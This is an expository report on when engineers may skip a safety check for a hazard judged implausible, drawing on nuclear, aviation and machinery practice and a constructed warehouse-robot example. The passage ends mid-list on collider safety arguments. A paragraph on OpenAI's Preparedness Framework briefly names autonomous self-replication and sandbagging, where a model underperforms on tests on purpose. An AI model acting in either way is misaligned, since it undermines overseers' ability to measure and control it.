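# When judging a hazard implausible justifies skipping a safety check in learned systems

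## How a hazard comes to be left unchecked

Safety engineering means finding out how a machine, a plant or a piece of software could hurt people, and making that harm rare or mild enough to accept. Much of it consists of checks, such as tests, calculations and occasionally mathematical proofs. No project runs every possible check, and engineers often skip one because the hazard it covers cannot credibly occur, such as pack ice damaging a desert pipeline.

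This kind of reasoning is often sound, and few products would reach the market without it. But when it is wrong, the mistake is hard to notice, because dropping a hazard early also removes the later work that would have revealed the error. This is true of bridges and reactors as well as computers. The problem takes a particular form in learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

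### The basic terms

A hazard is a state or event that could lead to harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general international standard for machine designers, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and harm as injury or damage to health. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) also counts damage to property and the environment.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A bare high-voltage cable is a hazard even if nobody goes near it, but the risk depends on who goes near it, how often, and whether they can avoid it in time.

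Safety verification means tests, analysis or proof meant to show that a system meets a stated safety requirement. A safety check is one piece of it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) separates verification (did the engineers build the system correctly?) from validation (did they build the right system?). Because verification depends on a stated requirement, there is nothing to verify if nobody has written one.

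A system's operating context is everything it encounters in use, including inputs, users, tools, connected equipment and surroundings. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or rural residents. Its error rate can rise even if the software has not changed.

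A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, since an adequate one is very difficult to write and difficult to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the arguments hold only while the stated context and assumptions hold.

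### A constructed example: the warehouse robot

Suppose a company builds a robot to carry pallets around a warehouse. Its camera feeds a person detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to mark where people are in each frame. The robot brakes when the detector marks someone in its path. The developers test the detector on adults who stand, crouch, wear high-visibility vests or are half hidden behind shelving. They never test it on children, because the site bars children and gate staff enforce the rule.

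The hazard here is that the robot fails to detect a child in its path, and the omitted check is a test of the detector on children. The hazard remains implausible only if no child gets onto the warehouse floor while the robot is running, so omitting the test depends on that premise.

That premise is about the building. The developers do not know whether the detector would recognise a child, and they claim only that it will never need to. To check that claim, they would have to look at the gate, the rule and the people who come to work there, because studying the neural network could not settle it.

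The setting helps the developers' case. The National Academies give a warehouse moving device as an example of a machine whose environment can be "reasonably predictable", unlike a self-driving car's. But ISO requires designers to consider the exposure of visitors and the public, including children, wherever it is reasonably foreseeable. So the developers need to argue that a child on the floor is not reasonably foreseeable, and a policy of not admitting children is only the start of that argument.

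### From the list of hazards to the test

Published procedures for hazard analysis have different numbers of steps (five in ISO's, eight in both the Department of Defense's and the National Academies'), but the steps follow much the same order.

Under ISO's procedure, designers first set the limits of the machine, including who will use it, where and for how long, and what misuse they can reasonably foresee. For machines that contain AI, the limits also include details such as the type of training data. The designers then list the hazards, and the list is meant to be long. They must go through the machine's whole life from transport to scrapping, and every task that brings a person near it, including cleaning, clearing a jam and restarting after an unplanned stop. They must also consider how the machine can malfunction, and the draft now counts "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI as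 a malfunction. For the robot, the list might include a crushed foot, a dropped pallet, a battery fire, and separate entries for failing to see a standing worker, a crouching worker and a child.

Next the analysts estimate severity and likelihood. The Department of Defense uses a grid with four grades of severity, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and six levels of probability, from Frequent to Eliminated. Each square is rated High, Serious, Medium or Low risk, except that an eliminated hazard is listed as eliminated. A robot that runs over a child could kill the child, so the severity is Catastrophic however unlikely the accident is.

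At some point in this process, the analysts screen out some hazards, dropping them from further analysis as not credible. Some industries define "not credible" with a number, and others rely on judgement. For the remaining hazards, the engineers set safety requirements and choose measures to meet them, such as a slower speed, a better sensor or a barrier. Finally, they verify that the system meets the requirements and that the measures work.

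None of the three procedures has a separate screening step, and screening can happen at several points. In IEEE's overview, *Hazard Analysis*, the first task is to list all "credible" hazard scenarios, so somebody has already done some screening before the list exists, quite possibly in their head. ISO likewise asks for "reasonably foreseeable" hazards and leaves misuse that is not readily predictable out of the assessment. The Department of Defense is stricter. Its lowest level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that have become incapable of occurring, and training, warnings or doctrine cannot move a hazard there. A site rule against children relies on training and warnings, so the child could be rated Improbable at best, and a mishap that is both Catastrophic and Improbable still carries a Medium rating. The hazard would stay on record, and somebody would have to accept it formally. If the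 robot's developers instead follow ISO's scheme and write "adults only" into the limits of the machine, the child may never be listed.

How much disappears along with a dropped hazard is easiest to see in the method of Paterson and colleagues, who work through the case of a camera system that recognises road signs for a self-driving car. The chain runs as follows:

- The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed.
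- From this the engineers derive a requirement for the detector: it must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- They translate that into a requirement on the learned model, a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The model has to keep up that score in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
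- The requirements on the model determine the requirements on the data, in other words which pictures somebody has to go out and collect.
- The pictures go into separate sets for developing the model, for internal testing and for final verification by people independent of the developers.

Each link takes its content from the link above. If the hazard at the top is left out, so are the requirement, the pictures and the test, and there can be no failed test to make someone reconsider. Independent verifiers may miss the gap because they check the model against the same safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues base their argument on the stated assumption that the wider safety process identified the right requirements. A safety case for the warehouse robot could therefore be complete and free of internal error but contain nothing about children.

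According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. If nobody asks for pictures of children, the detector probably learns from few or none, so deciding not to test on children may also make the robot worse at detecting them.

Paterson and colleagues describe a similar omission that looks harmless. Their car will drive in Britain, but the available pictures come from Germany, so the developers remove pictures containing signs that do not occur on British roads. This is sensible as long as the car stays in Britain.

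### Four reasons for a missing test

If the robot's test file does not mention children, a reader cannot tell why. Real documents have the same problem. In its standard on the distances that keep people's limbs out of machinery, ISO (2019) does not consider data for preventing children from reaching a danger zone with their legs. A reader cannot tell from that line alone whether the committee thought children would not be there, lacked the measurements, or had some other reason. Such a gap can have at least four explanations.

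*The developers judged the hazard not credible.* They considered the possibility of a child in the robot's path and concluded that it would not happen. This report is about that judgement and the skipped safety check that results from it.

*They judged it credible but tolerable.* They expect that a child may get in once in a while and accept the remaining risk, perhaps because the robot moves at walking pace and has a soft bumper. ISO defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on society's current values, with the law as a minimum. The Department of Defense wants a designated authority to accept such a risk before anyone is exposed to it, and wants a user representative to agree as well if the risk has one of the two highest ratings. If a child does walk in, developers who said it would not happen were wrong, but those who said it would happen rarely and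 do little damage may still be right.

A credible and serious hazard can go unchecked because no adequate test for it exists. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a dangerous capability of its AI models when the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five criteria, so a plausible and severe danger can miss the tracked list because nobody can yet measure it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts capabilities that could do severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria in a separate group, the Research Categories. The Decoder says these include autonomous replication (a model that copies itself and keeps itself running) and sandbagging (a model that underperforms on tests on purpose), and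 describes the group as areas with limited understanding or insufficient methods of evaluation. OpenAI does not call these dangers implausible, and it is paying for research into how to assess them. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

*Nobody thought of it.* In this case no one made a judgement about the hazard, so there is no premise to examine and nobody to ask about it. ISO notes that designers can act only on hazards they have identified. The remedy is to search more widely. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns".

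In practice people drift from one of these to another, usually ending at "not credible" because that answer lets them stop analysing the hazard. A team with no way to estimate how often children get into warehouses may notice that it has never heard of an accident and dismiss the hazard. ISO warns against presuming that a risk is low because there is no history of accidents.

### Why some screening is unavoidable

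Developers have to screen out some hazards because a list of hazards has no natural end. A list for a robot might start with a child in its path, then add a child behind a glass door, a child in a dark coat, an adult asleep on the floor, an adult carrying a mirror, and a visitor in a bear costume. Anyone could split each of these into many more cases.

Developers can run only a finite number of tests, but a single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values, as Paterson and colleagues note. The National Academies state that developers cannot collect data for every combination of inputs, such as every camera image paired with every reading from a laser scanner. Even when inputs are described coarsely, the number of combinations grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues vary six features of their stop sign images (rain, fog, angle of glare, ambient light, obstruction, damage)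 over three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations. A seventh feature with three levels would make it 5,184. Some of these will be impossible in practice, but all of them concern one type of sign. Mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but so far only for narrow properties, and the methods do not scale to the large networks used in industry. Paterson and colleagues conclude that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

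Somebody has to decide which hazards deserve a check, and they can get it wrong in two ways. One is to skip a check that was needed. For example, a cleaner brings her daughter to work during the school holidays, the gate staff know them both and let them in, and a robot that was never checked for how it responds to children does not brake for the girl.

The other mistake is to spend effort on an unnecessary check. Suppose no child ever enters the building, but the team has spent two months collecting pictures of children, getting consent from their parents, relabelling data and rerunning tests. This wastes money, and it can also reduce safety if the team took those two months from testing on workers who crouch behind shelving, whom the robot encounters every day. If one of those workers were later injured, probably nobody would trace the injury back to the tests on children.

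## What engineers mean by a hazard that is not credible

Several industries have an official phrase for a hazard that designers may set aside, but the phrases differ in meaning. Designers need a lot of evidence to use some of them, but US reactor builders in the 1970s needed almost none to use one. The phrases also differ in what designers may omit, which can be a calculation, a piece of protective equipment or just a paragraph in a report.

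### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to describe the worst accident they thought could really happen to it. *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) traces the history of this "maximum credible accident". By definition, no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would expose the surrounding public to more radiation. A company that named this accident was therefore also claiming that worse ones would not happen and that nobody had to plan for them.

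Engineers attached no numerical probability to the claim that an accident was not credible, and applicants for reactor licences decided for themselves which accidents were credible. In 1959 the licensing director of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated US reactors, complained that applicants' estimates of the worst credible accident varied widely. He attributed this partly to differences between the plants, but more to differences in engineering judgement.

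The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) reduced the room for judgement. It required applicants to assume a release of radioactive material at least as hazardous as that from any credible accident, which in practice meant assuming that much of the core had melted. Applicants then calculated how much empty land the reactor needed around it. A person standing at the site boundary for the first two hours of the release was to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, the dose that radiation workers could then take once in a lifetime in an emergency.

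As Parillo points out, these calculations assumed that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate. The maximum credible accident therefore also depended on the judgement that a melting core would not breach the containment.

The AEC required a minimum distance between a reactor and any densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people, partly to protect against worse accidents, which it called "conceivable, although highly improbable". A 1961 draft had included the explicit objective that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not kill a catastrophic number of people. The AEC left this objective out of the final rule after several commenters objected to the wording. For novel reactors, it wanted more isolation or more safety equipment to make up for the lack of operating experience.

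F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought it arbitrary to base regulation on a chosen set of accidents. In 1967, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed considering a whole spectrum of accidents and assigning each a probability. His curve set the largest acceptable radioactive release for each level of probability. This scheme replaces the judgment of whether an accident is credible with an estimate of how likely it is.

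### Class 9 accidents

US law requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects they approve. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed an Annex to its regulations that told applicants which reactor accidents to discuss in their environmental reports. The Annex sorted accidents into nine classes by severity and probability. Class 1 accidents were too trivial to discuss. Class 9 accidents involved a series of failures more severe than anything the plant's protective systems were designed for. People came to use "Class 9" loosely for any accident that melted the core.

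The AEC accepted that the consequences of a Class 9 accident could be severe. But it said that such accidents were "sufficiently remote in probability that the environmental risk is extremely low", so applicants did not need to discuss them. It cited multiple physical barriers, quality assurance, continued surveillance and testing, and conservative design, but gave no probability or calculation. Commenters complained at the time that the AEC had offered no analysis to show that Class 9 accidents were rare enough to ignore.

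The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described what followed in a policy statement sent for publication with *Request for Transmittal of Statement of Interim Policy* (Denton, 1980). The AEC never turned the Annex into a final rule, but its staff followed it anyway, and so did the NRC after it took over reactor regulation in 1975. The NRC's *NEPA Review of Accident Risks* describes a typical accident review as a two-page narrative explaining why the risks were low and a one-page table of consequences that left out Class 9. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior both asked for numerical estimates of Class 9 accidents.

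In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed study of the risks of nuclear accidents, seemed to give some support to the conclusion reached in 1971, and environmental statements began to cite it. The NRC later conceded that the study obviously could not have been the basis for that conclusion. In 1978 a review group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that their error bounds were "greatly understated".

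The exclusion survived a court challenge in December 1978, when a federal appeals court rejected the claim that the NRC had broken the law by ignoring the possibility of a major accident at a planned Florida plant. Earlier cases had established that the NRC need not consider Class 9 accidents, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). Three months after the ruling, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

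The NRC withdrew the Annex in 1980, first because it excluded from the reports the accidents that made up most of the risk, according to the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC also found the definition of Class 9 too imprecise to use, and its staff called the class a "vaguely defined grouping" in an options paper. Environmental statements now had to cover accidents that melt the core and give about equal attention to the probability of a release and the probabilities of its consequences.

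The Commission added that it expected the new analyses to reach much the same conclusions as the old ones, and that the change showed no lack of confidence in earlier statements. Commissioners Gilinsky and Bradford objected that those sentences were inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal of what they called an erroneous position. For nine years the Commission had told the public that the risks were low without an analysis that supported the claim, though the majority may have been right about the risks.

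The exclusion also had limits that nobody had written down clearly. When one group proposed a reactor cooled by liquid metal and another proposed floating power stations, NRC staff asked for analyses to support the claim that Class 9 risks were as low as at ordinary plants. Both projects fell well behind schedule, apparently because the applicants had not realised that the exclusion covered only a limited range of designs and sites.

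Calling an accident nearly impossible can also be meant to win public acceptance. Goumri (2022) describes nuclear experts who hoped to do this by showing that a disaster they could not rule out altogether was unlikely enough. This motive is a reason to ask for the evidence, though it does not make the judgement wrong.

### Practical elimination, extreme improbability and fault exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants call for conditions that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material to be "practically eliminated". Designers can meet this requirement by showing that the conditions are physically impossible, or by showing "with a high level of confidence" that they are extremely unlikely. A designer can sometimes make an accident impossible by removing something the accident depends on. For example, a warehouse robot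 could not crush anybody if its motor were too weak.

The IAEA's definition contains no number, and the agency warns against basing a claim that a hazard is not credible on a calculated probability alone. If the claim is accepted, the designers do not have to provide equipment to cope with the accident after it happens.

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failure conditions in large aeroplanes, roughly those that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". They interpret this as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, low enough that they don't expect such a condition to occur in the combined operating life of all aircraft of that type.

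The figure comes from some simple arithmetic in the regulators' advisory material. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, with roughly a tenth of those due to the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the limit equally among them:

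10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

The advisory material for aircraft certification describes as arbitrary its assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. European rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however small its calculated probability.

A manufacturer that meets these requirements does not have to show that the aircraft would survive the condition, but it must still carry out the failure analysis, because otherwise it has nothing to compare with the limit. In aviation, then, "extremely improbable" is the result of a safety check, so a manufacturer cannot use it as a reason to skip that check.

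Machine builders have a more modest version called fault exclusion, from ISO 13849, the standard for the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops a robot when somebody presses the emergency button. Designers of such a circuit normally work through the ways its components can fail. They may leave out a fault because it is technically improbable, because general engineering experience rules it out, or because of the requirements of the application. The standard sets no probability threshold, but it requires a detailed justification in the machine's technical documentation.

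A short circuit between two wires is a typical case. Designers can exclude it if, for example, the wires are permanently installed and a duct protects them from damage. They then do not have to design the circuit to detect that short. The exclusion depends on the duct, so it is no longer justified if a maintenance crew removes the duct.

### Discounting the gross failure of a pressure vessel

The most demanding version applies to the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds a reactor's core and coolant. If a large one burst, the radiological consequences would almost certainly be unacceptable, and plants often have no protection against such a failure. British operators therefore argue that the vessel will not burst. The industry has traditionally called this argument "incredibility of failure". The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) refers to discounting gross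 failure, meaning a sudden large break rather than a leak.

ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) explains that UK nuclear operators must show that their plant's safety measures can handle any fault that could have serious consequences and is likely to start more often than once in 100,000 years. Operators can leave rarer faults out of this analysis, although those faults may still appear in the plant's probability calculations and studies of severe accidents.

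Discounting gross failure is a much bigger step, and ONR neither seeks nor encourages it. *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), an ONR guide for its inspectors, says that a case for doing so "carries a high burden of proof" and that nobody can make one just by asserting that a vessel is robust. An operator should make such a case only if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable or it cannot show that they would be acceptable, not to save time on analysing them. Unlike most screening, which removes hazards that look minor, this kind is meant for the worst failure in the plant.

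#### What the numbers mean

The ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) give a rule of thumb for the lowest vessel failure rate an operator can plausibly claim. ONR does not find rates much lower than one in ten million to one in a hundred million per vessel year plausible. This limits what inspectors will believe, so an operator cannot pass simply by calculating a smaller number. A claimed rate of one in ten billion would give inspectors more reason to doubt the calculation than to think the vessel safer.

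Failure records cannot confirm a rate as low as one failure in ten million vessel years, because 500 vessels would have to run for 20,000 years to build up that much experience. Theoretical models cannot fill this gap because there are too few real failures to test them against. A very low figure also does not account for argument error, the possibility that the reasoning behind it is flawed.

The limit for an individual pipe weld is lower, at around one in a hundred million to one in a billion per weld year. But a plant has many welds. If an operator discounted the failure of 1,000 of them at one in a hundred million each, the combined rate would be:

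1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵ per year

That is once in 100,000 years, which puts the failures back at the ordinary cut-off. ONR therefore says operators should not rely on this kind of claim for large numbers of welds.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is less strict than one in ten million per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so an aircraft that flew continuously at the aviation limit would suffer a given catastrophic condition about once in 114,000 years, nearly ninety times as often as once in ten million years.

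ONR also suggests that inspectors consider how bad the failure would be. It has a risk target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, and the release from a burst vessel could be up to about 100 times larger than that target implies. ONR reasons that a failure causing a release that large should also be 100 times rarer.

#### What the operator has to show

Since the numbers cannot carry the argument, the operator has to make it with evidence about the vessel itself. ONR lists sixteen kinds, which come down to the following:

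- The design uses proven features and materials. The designers have specified the loads in normal running, faults and accidents, and have analysed how the vessel could fail or degrade.
- Tests confirm that the steel and the welds have the right properties, especially strength and resistance to fracture.
- The manufacturer worked to high standards and inspected the vessel as it was being made.
- Inspectors examine the vessel before it enters service and again during its life, so that they find defects before these can grow large enough to break it.
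- The plant runs within defined limits, with equipment such as overpressure protection to back them up, and staff monitor both the operating conditions and the condition of the steel.
- The operator checks that the plant stays within the assumptions of the safety case, responds to deviations, learns from other plants and controls repairs.

About half of the sixteen items concern the vessel once it is in service. An operator that decides during design to discount gross failure therefore takes on obligations that last as long as the reactor runs.

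Beyond compliance with a recognised design code, ONR expects measures such as third-party surveillance, repeat inspections, checks on the steel's composition, and proof that the inspection methods can find the defects they are meant to find. The operator must also show that the failure of something else, such as a pipe that breaks and whips round under pressure, would not put undue strain on the vessel.

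#### Arguments with several legs

The evidence supports more than one argument, and ONR calls such a safety case multi-legged. The case for Sizewell B, the UK's first civil pressurised water reactor, established this approach. One part, "achievement of integrity", was the argument that the vessel was well made, because the builders had followed an established code and added measures for design, materials, quality assurance and inspection. The other part, "demonstration of integrity", was the argument that the vessel could tolerate a defect if it had one.

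For the tolerance argument in new reactor designs, ONR considers it an acceptable target if the largest defect that the vessel can tolerate at the end of its life is at least twice the size of one that inspectors can detect, after allowing for deterioration in service. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack 10 mm deep, and such a crack could grow by another 2 mm. To meet the target, the vessel would have to tolerate a crack of at least 2 × (10 + 2) = 24 mm.

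Inspectors judge each leg separately before they judge the whole case. They also look for anything that could weaken several legs at once, such as a flaw in how the vessel was inspected. If the ultrasonic equipment misses a certain type of crack, the operator will be wrong both about whether the vessel has any and about the largest crack it might contain. This is a good reason for ONR's requirement that operators use several different inspections and have the methods qualified.

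In 2012 inspectors found thousands of defects in the steel of the reactor vessel at Doel 3 in Belgium, which had been in service for thirty years, and then found similar ones at Tihange 2. Hydrogen had cracked the steel during manufacture. The original inspectors could have detected the defects and should have reported them, and nobody has explained why they did not. In British terms, the argument from good manufacture had failed. The Belgian regulator accepted the separate argument that the vessels could tolerate the defects, and let both plants restart.

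In 1996, inspectors at Sizewell A, an older British station, found cracks up to 25 mm deep and 4.4 m long in boiler shells 57 mm thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment in the early 1960s. ONR concludes that manufacturing controls had not prevented the defects and that periodic inspection was worth doing. It also blames the choice of an unusual steel, which is why its list includes "proven materials".

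A familiar steel is not always enough, however. For the Flamanville 3 reactor in France, the manufacturer used an established type of steel but cast it in larger ingots and by a different method. Tests on a similar part found too much carbon near the centre. In an impact test, the steel absorbed 52 joules on average, below the 80 the design code required.

ONR accepts that some items of evidence may be imperfect, but it wants enough overlapping measures that no single shortcoming can by itself lead to gross failure. Operators must also meet a minimum standard regardless of cost. British law generally requires them to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that takes cost and effort into account, but ONR applies this test only to improvements above the minimum.

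If the operator has tried every practical way to strengthen the case and still cannot meet the standard, it has to do the analysis it had hoped to leave out and consider what would happen if the vessel burst. This could include a study of the short-term and long-term effects beyond the site.

The practice remains in place. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, states the aim as making gross failure so unlikely that it "need not be further considered" in the design basis, the conditions the plant's design must withstand. The draft still calls the approach demanding and advises operators to avoid it where they can.

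### What designers owe in return

An operator that discounts gross failure of a vessel does not have to analyze what would happen if the vessel burst, but it must know far more about the vessel than it otherwise would. The other forms of the claim that a hazard is not credible require less knowledge, though how much they require varies considerably.

| Form of the claim | Number | What designers may leave out | What they owe in return |
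|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum credible accident | None | Most planning for anything worse | A dose calculation for the assumed accident, and distance from large towns |
| Class 9 accident | None | Any discussion in the environmental report | Normally nothing specific to the plant |
| Practically eliminated | None in the definition | Equipment to cope with the accident | Proof that it is impossible, or high confidence that it is extremely unlikely |
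| Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Proof that the aircraft would survive | A failure analysis, and no single failure that could cause it |
| Fault exclusion | None | The effects of the excluded fault | A written justification |
| Discounted gross failure | Not plausible much below 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per vessel year | Analysis of the consequences | Evidence on design, steel, manufacture, inspection and operation, kept up for life |

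Class 9 is the clear exception to the pattern. The extra demands existed, but nobody had to connect them to the claim. The AEC could have replied that it already imposed them through each plant's separate safety review. But when the NRC withdrew the Annex, one reason it gave, in the statement Denton forwarded, was that the Annex did not adequately account for how those reviews dealt with preventing and limiting accidents.

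The AEC's reasons were reasonable. ONR also wants evidence of quality assurance, testing and conservative design, but in more detail. The AEC cited these once to cover all the ordinary reactors in the country, whereas a British operator has to produce the evidence for its own vessel. Fault exclusion requires a level of justification somewhere in between, and for two wires in a duct a few lines may be enough.

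The warehouse company's claim that no child will ever be in the robot's path would fit easily into a document like the Annex. An inspector who reasoned as ONR does would treat "children are not allowed on site" as a bare assertion and ask for the gate records, the procedure for when somebody gets past the gate, and incident reports from similar warehouses. She would probably also ask whether the robot stops for any object in its way, even one the detector does not recognise as a person. If the company had good answers, it could still leave out the test on children, although collecting the pictures for that test might have cost less than gathering the evidence.

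## How low a probability an argument or a clean test record can support

Engineers may call a hazard not credible because someone has assigned it a very low probability, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. They can estimate such a probability by reasoning from physics and the design, or by running the system many times and counting the failures. Usually neither method can support a probability anywhere near that low, because the reasoning may contain a mistake and nobody can run enough trials.

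### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Suppose scientists calculate in a safety report that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a reader should not simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the scientists' reasoning is sound. It cannot include the chance that they made a mistake they don't know about.

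Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe, which is what somebody deciding whether to go ahead needs to know.
- P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound. This is the figure in the safety report.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the probability that it has a flaw.
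- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It can still be small, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues take a solid-looking argument and suppose a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. They also suppose that, if it is, the catastrophe is still very unlikely, again one in a thousand:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

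The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the scientists had declared the catastrophe impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the result would still be one in a million.

Some evidence supports a flaw rate of one in a thousand. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model gives an estimated rate of between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if papers in every journal got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Retractions also miss flaws that nobody notices. But physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than biomedical researchers.

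There is no such evidence for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe given a flaw in the argument, and it matters just as much. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability would be about two in a billion, and the safety report would have been nearly right. The formula shows that a reader who accepts one in a billion must also believe that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is no more than about one in a billion, but it does not show that the true risk is one in a million.

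A flaw in an argument could mean that the risk is either higher or lower than reported, but a reported probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Allowing for a possible flaw would barely change a reported 10%. The UK nuclear regulator is reluctant to believe vessel failure rates much below one in a hundred million a year, which is a crude allowance for the same problem.

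### Adding a second argument

Another argument can reduce the risk that comes from flaws, provided it does not fail for the same reasons. Suppose a second team also arrives at one in a billion, by a different route, and that its argument has a one in a hundred chance of being flawed. This is a much weaker argument than the original. But if the flaws are independent, both arguments fail together only once in 100,000 times (10⁻³ × 10⁻²). If the chance of catastrophe is still one in a thousand when both fail:

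10⁻⁹ + (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 1.1 in a hundred million, some ninety times lower than with the original argument alone.

Now suppose that both teams took the same measurement from the same handbook, and that an error in this measurement is the only possible flaw in the original argument. Whenever the original argument fails, the second team's fails too. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a thousand again, and the overall probability returns to just over one in a million, so the second argument does nothing to lower it. Even if the shared measurement accounts for only a tenth of the original argument's chance of failure, the overall probability is about 1.1 in ten million, ten times what it would be if the arguments were fully independent.

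The warehouse company could easily make this mistake. It might argue that no child gets onto the floor, since the gate log lists no children and the incident file lists no near misses with children. Both records depend on staff writing things down. If people who let the cleaner's daughter in as a favour would rather not mention it, the second record adds little evidence to the first.

### Theory, model and calculation

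To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. For the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, the theory might be Newton's mechanics. The model describes this particular asteroid, including its position, speed and mass, and which other bodies pull on it. The calculation gets a probability out of the model. The theory and the model do not have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. The argument is sound if all three hold up:

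P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If each of these is 99.9%, the argument as a whole has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

Calculations go wrong more often than people expect. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt they are many orders of magnitude better, and think a reasonable guess is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

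An independent team can find mistakes like these by redoing the calculations. Recalculation would not have helped Lord Kelvin, who estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, because radioactive decay heats the Earth and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Ord and colleagues count this as a failure of theory. Leaving out radioactivity today would be a modelling error.

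### The collider safety reports

Particle colliders are the main test case in *Probing the Improbable*. Physicists had written detailed safety reports on them, and the feared accidents would have destroyed the Earth.

One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of itself. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. A 1999 analysis used this record to bound the risk at two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

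The argument that RHIC was safe because the Earth had survived so long had a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be alive to record its destruction. Even if such disasters were common, every observer would be living on a planet that had so far escaped. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held.

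Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this radiation, and a year later a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

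In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a more careful case with three layers:

- Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay.
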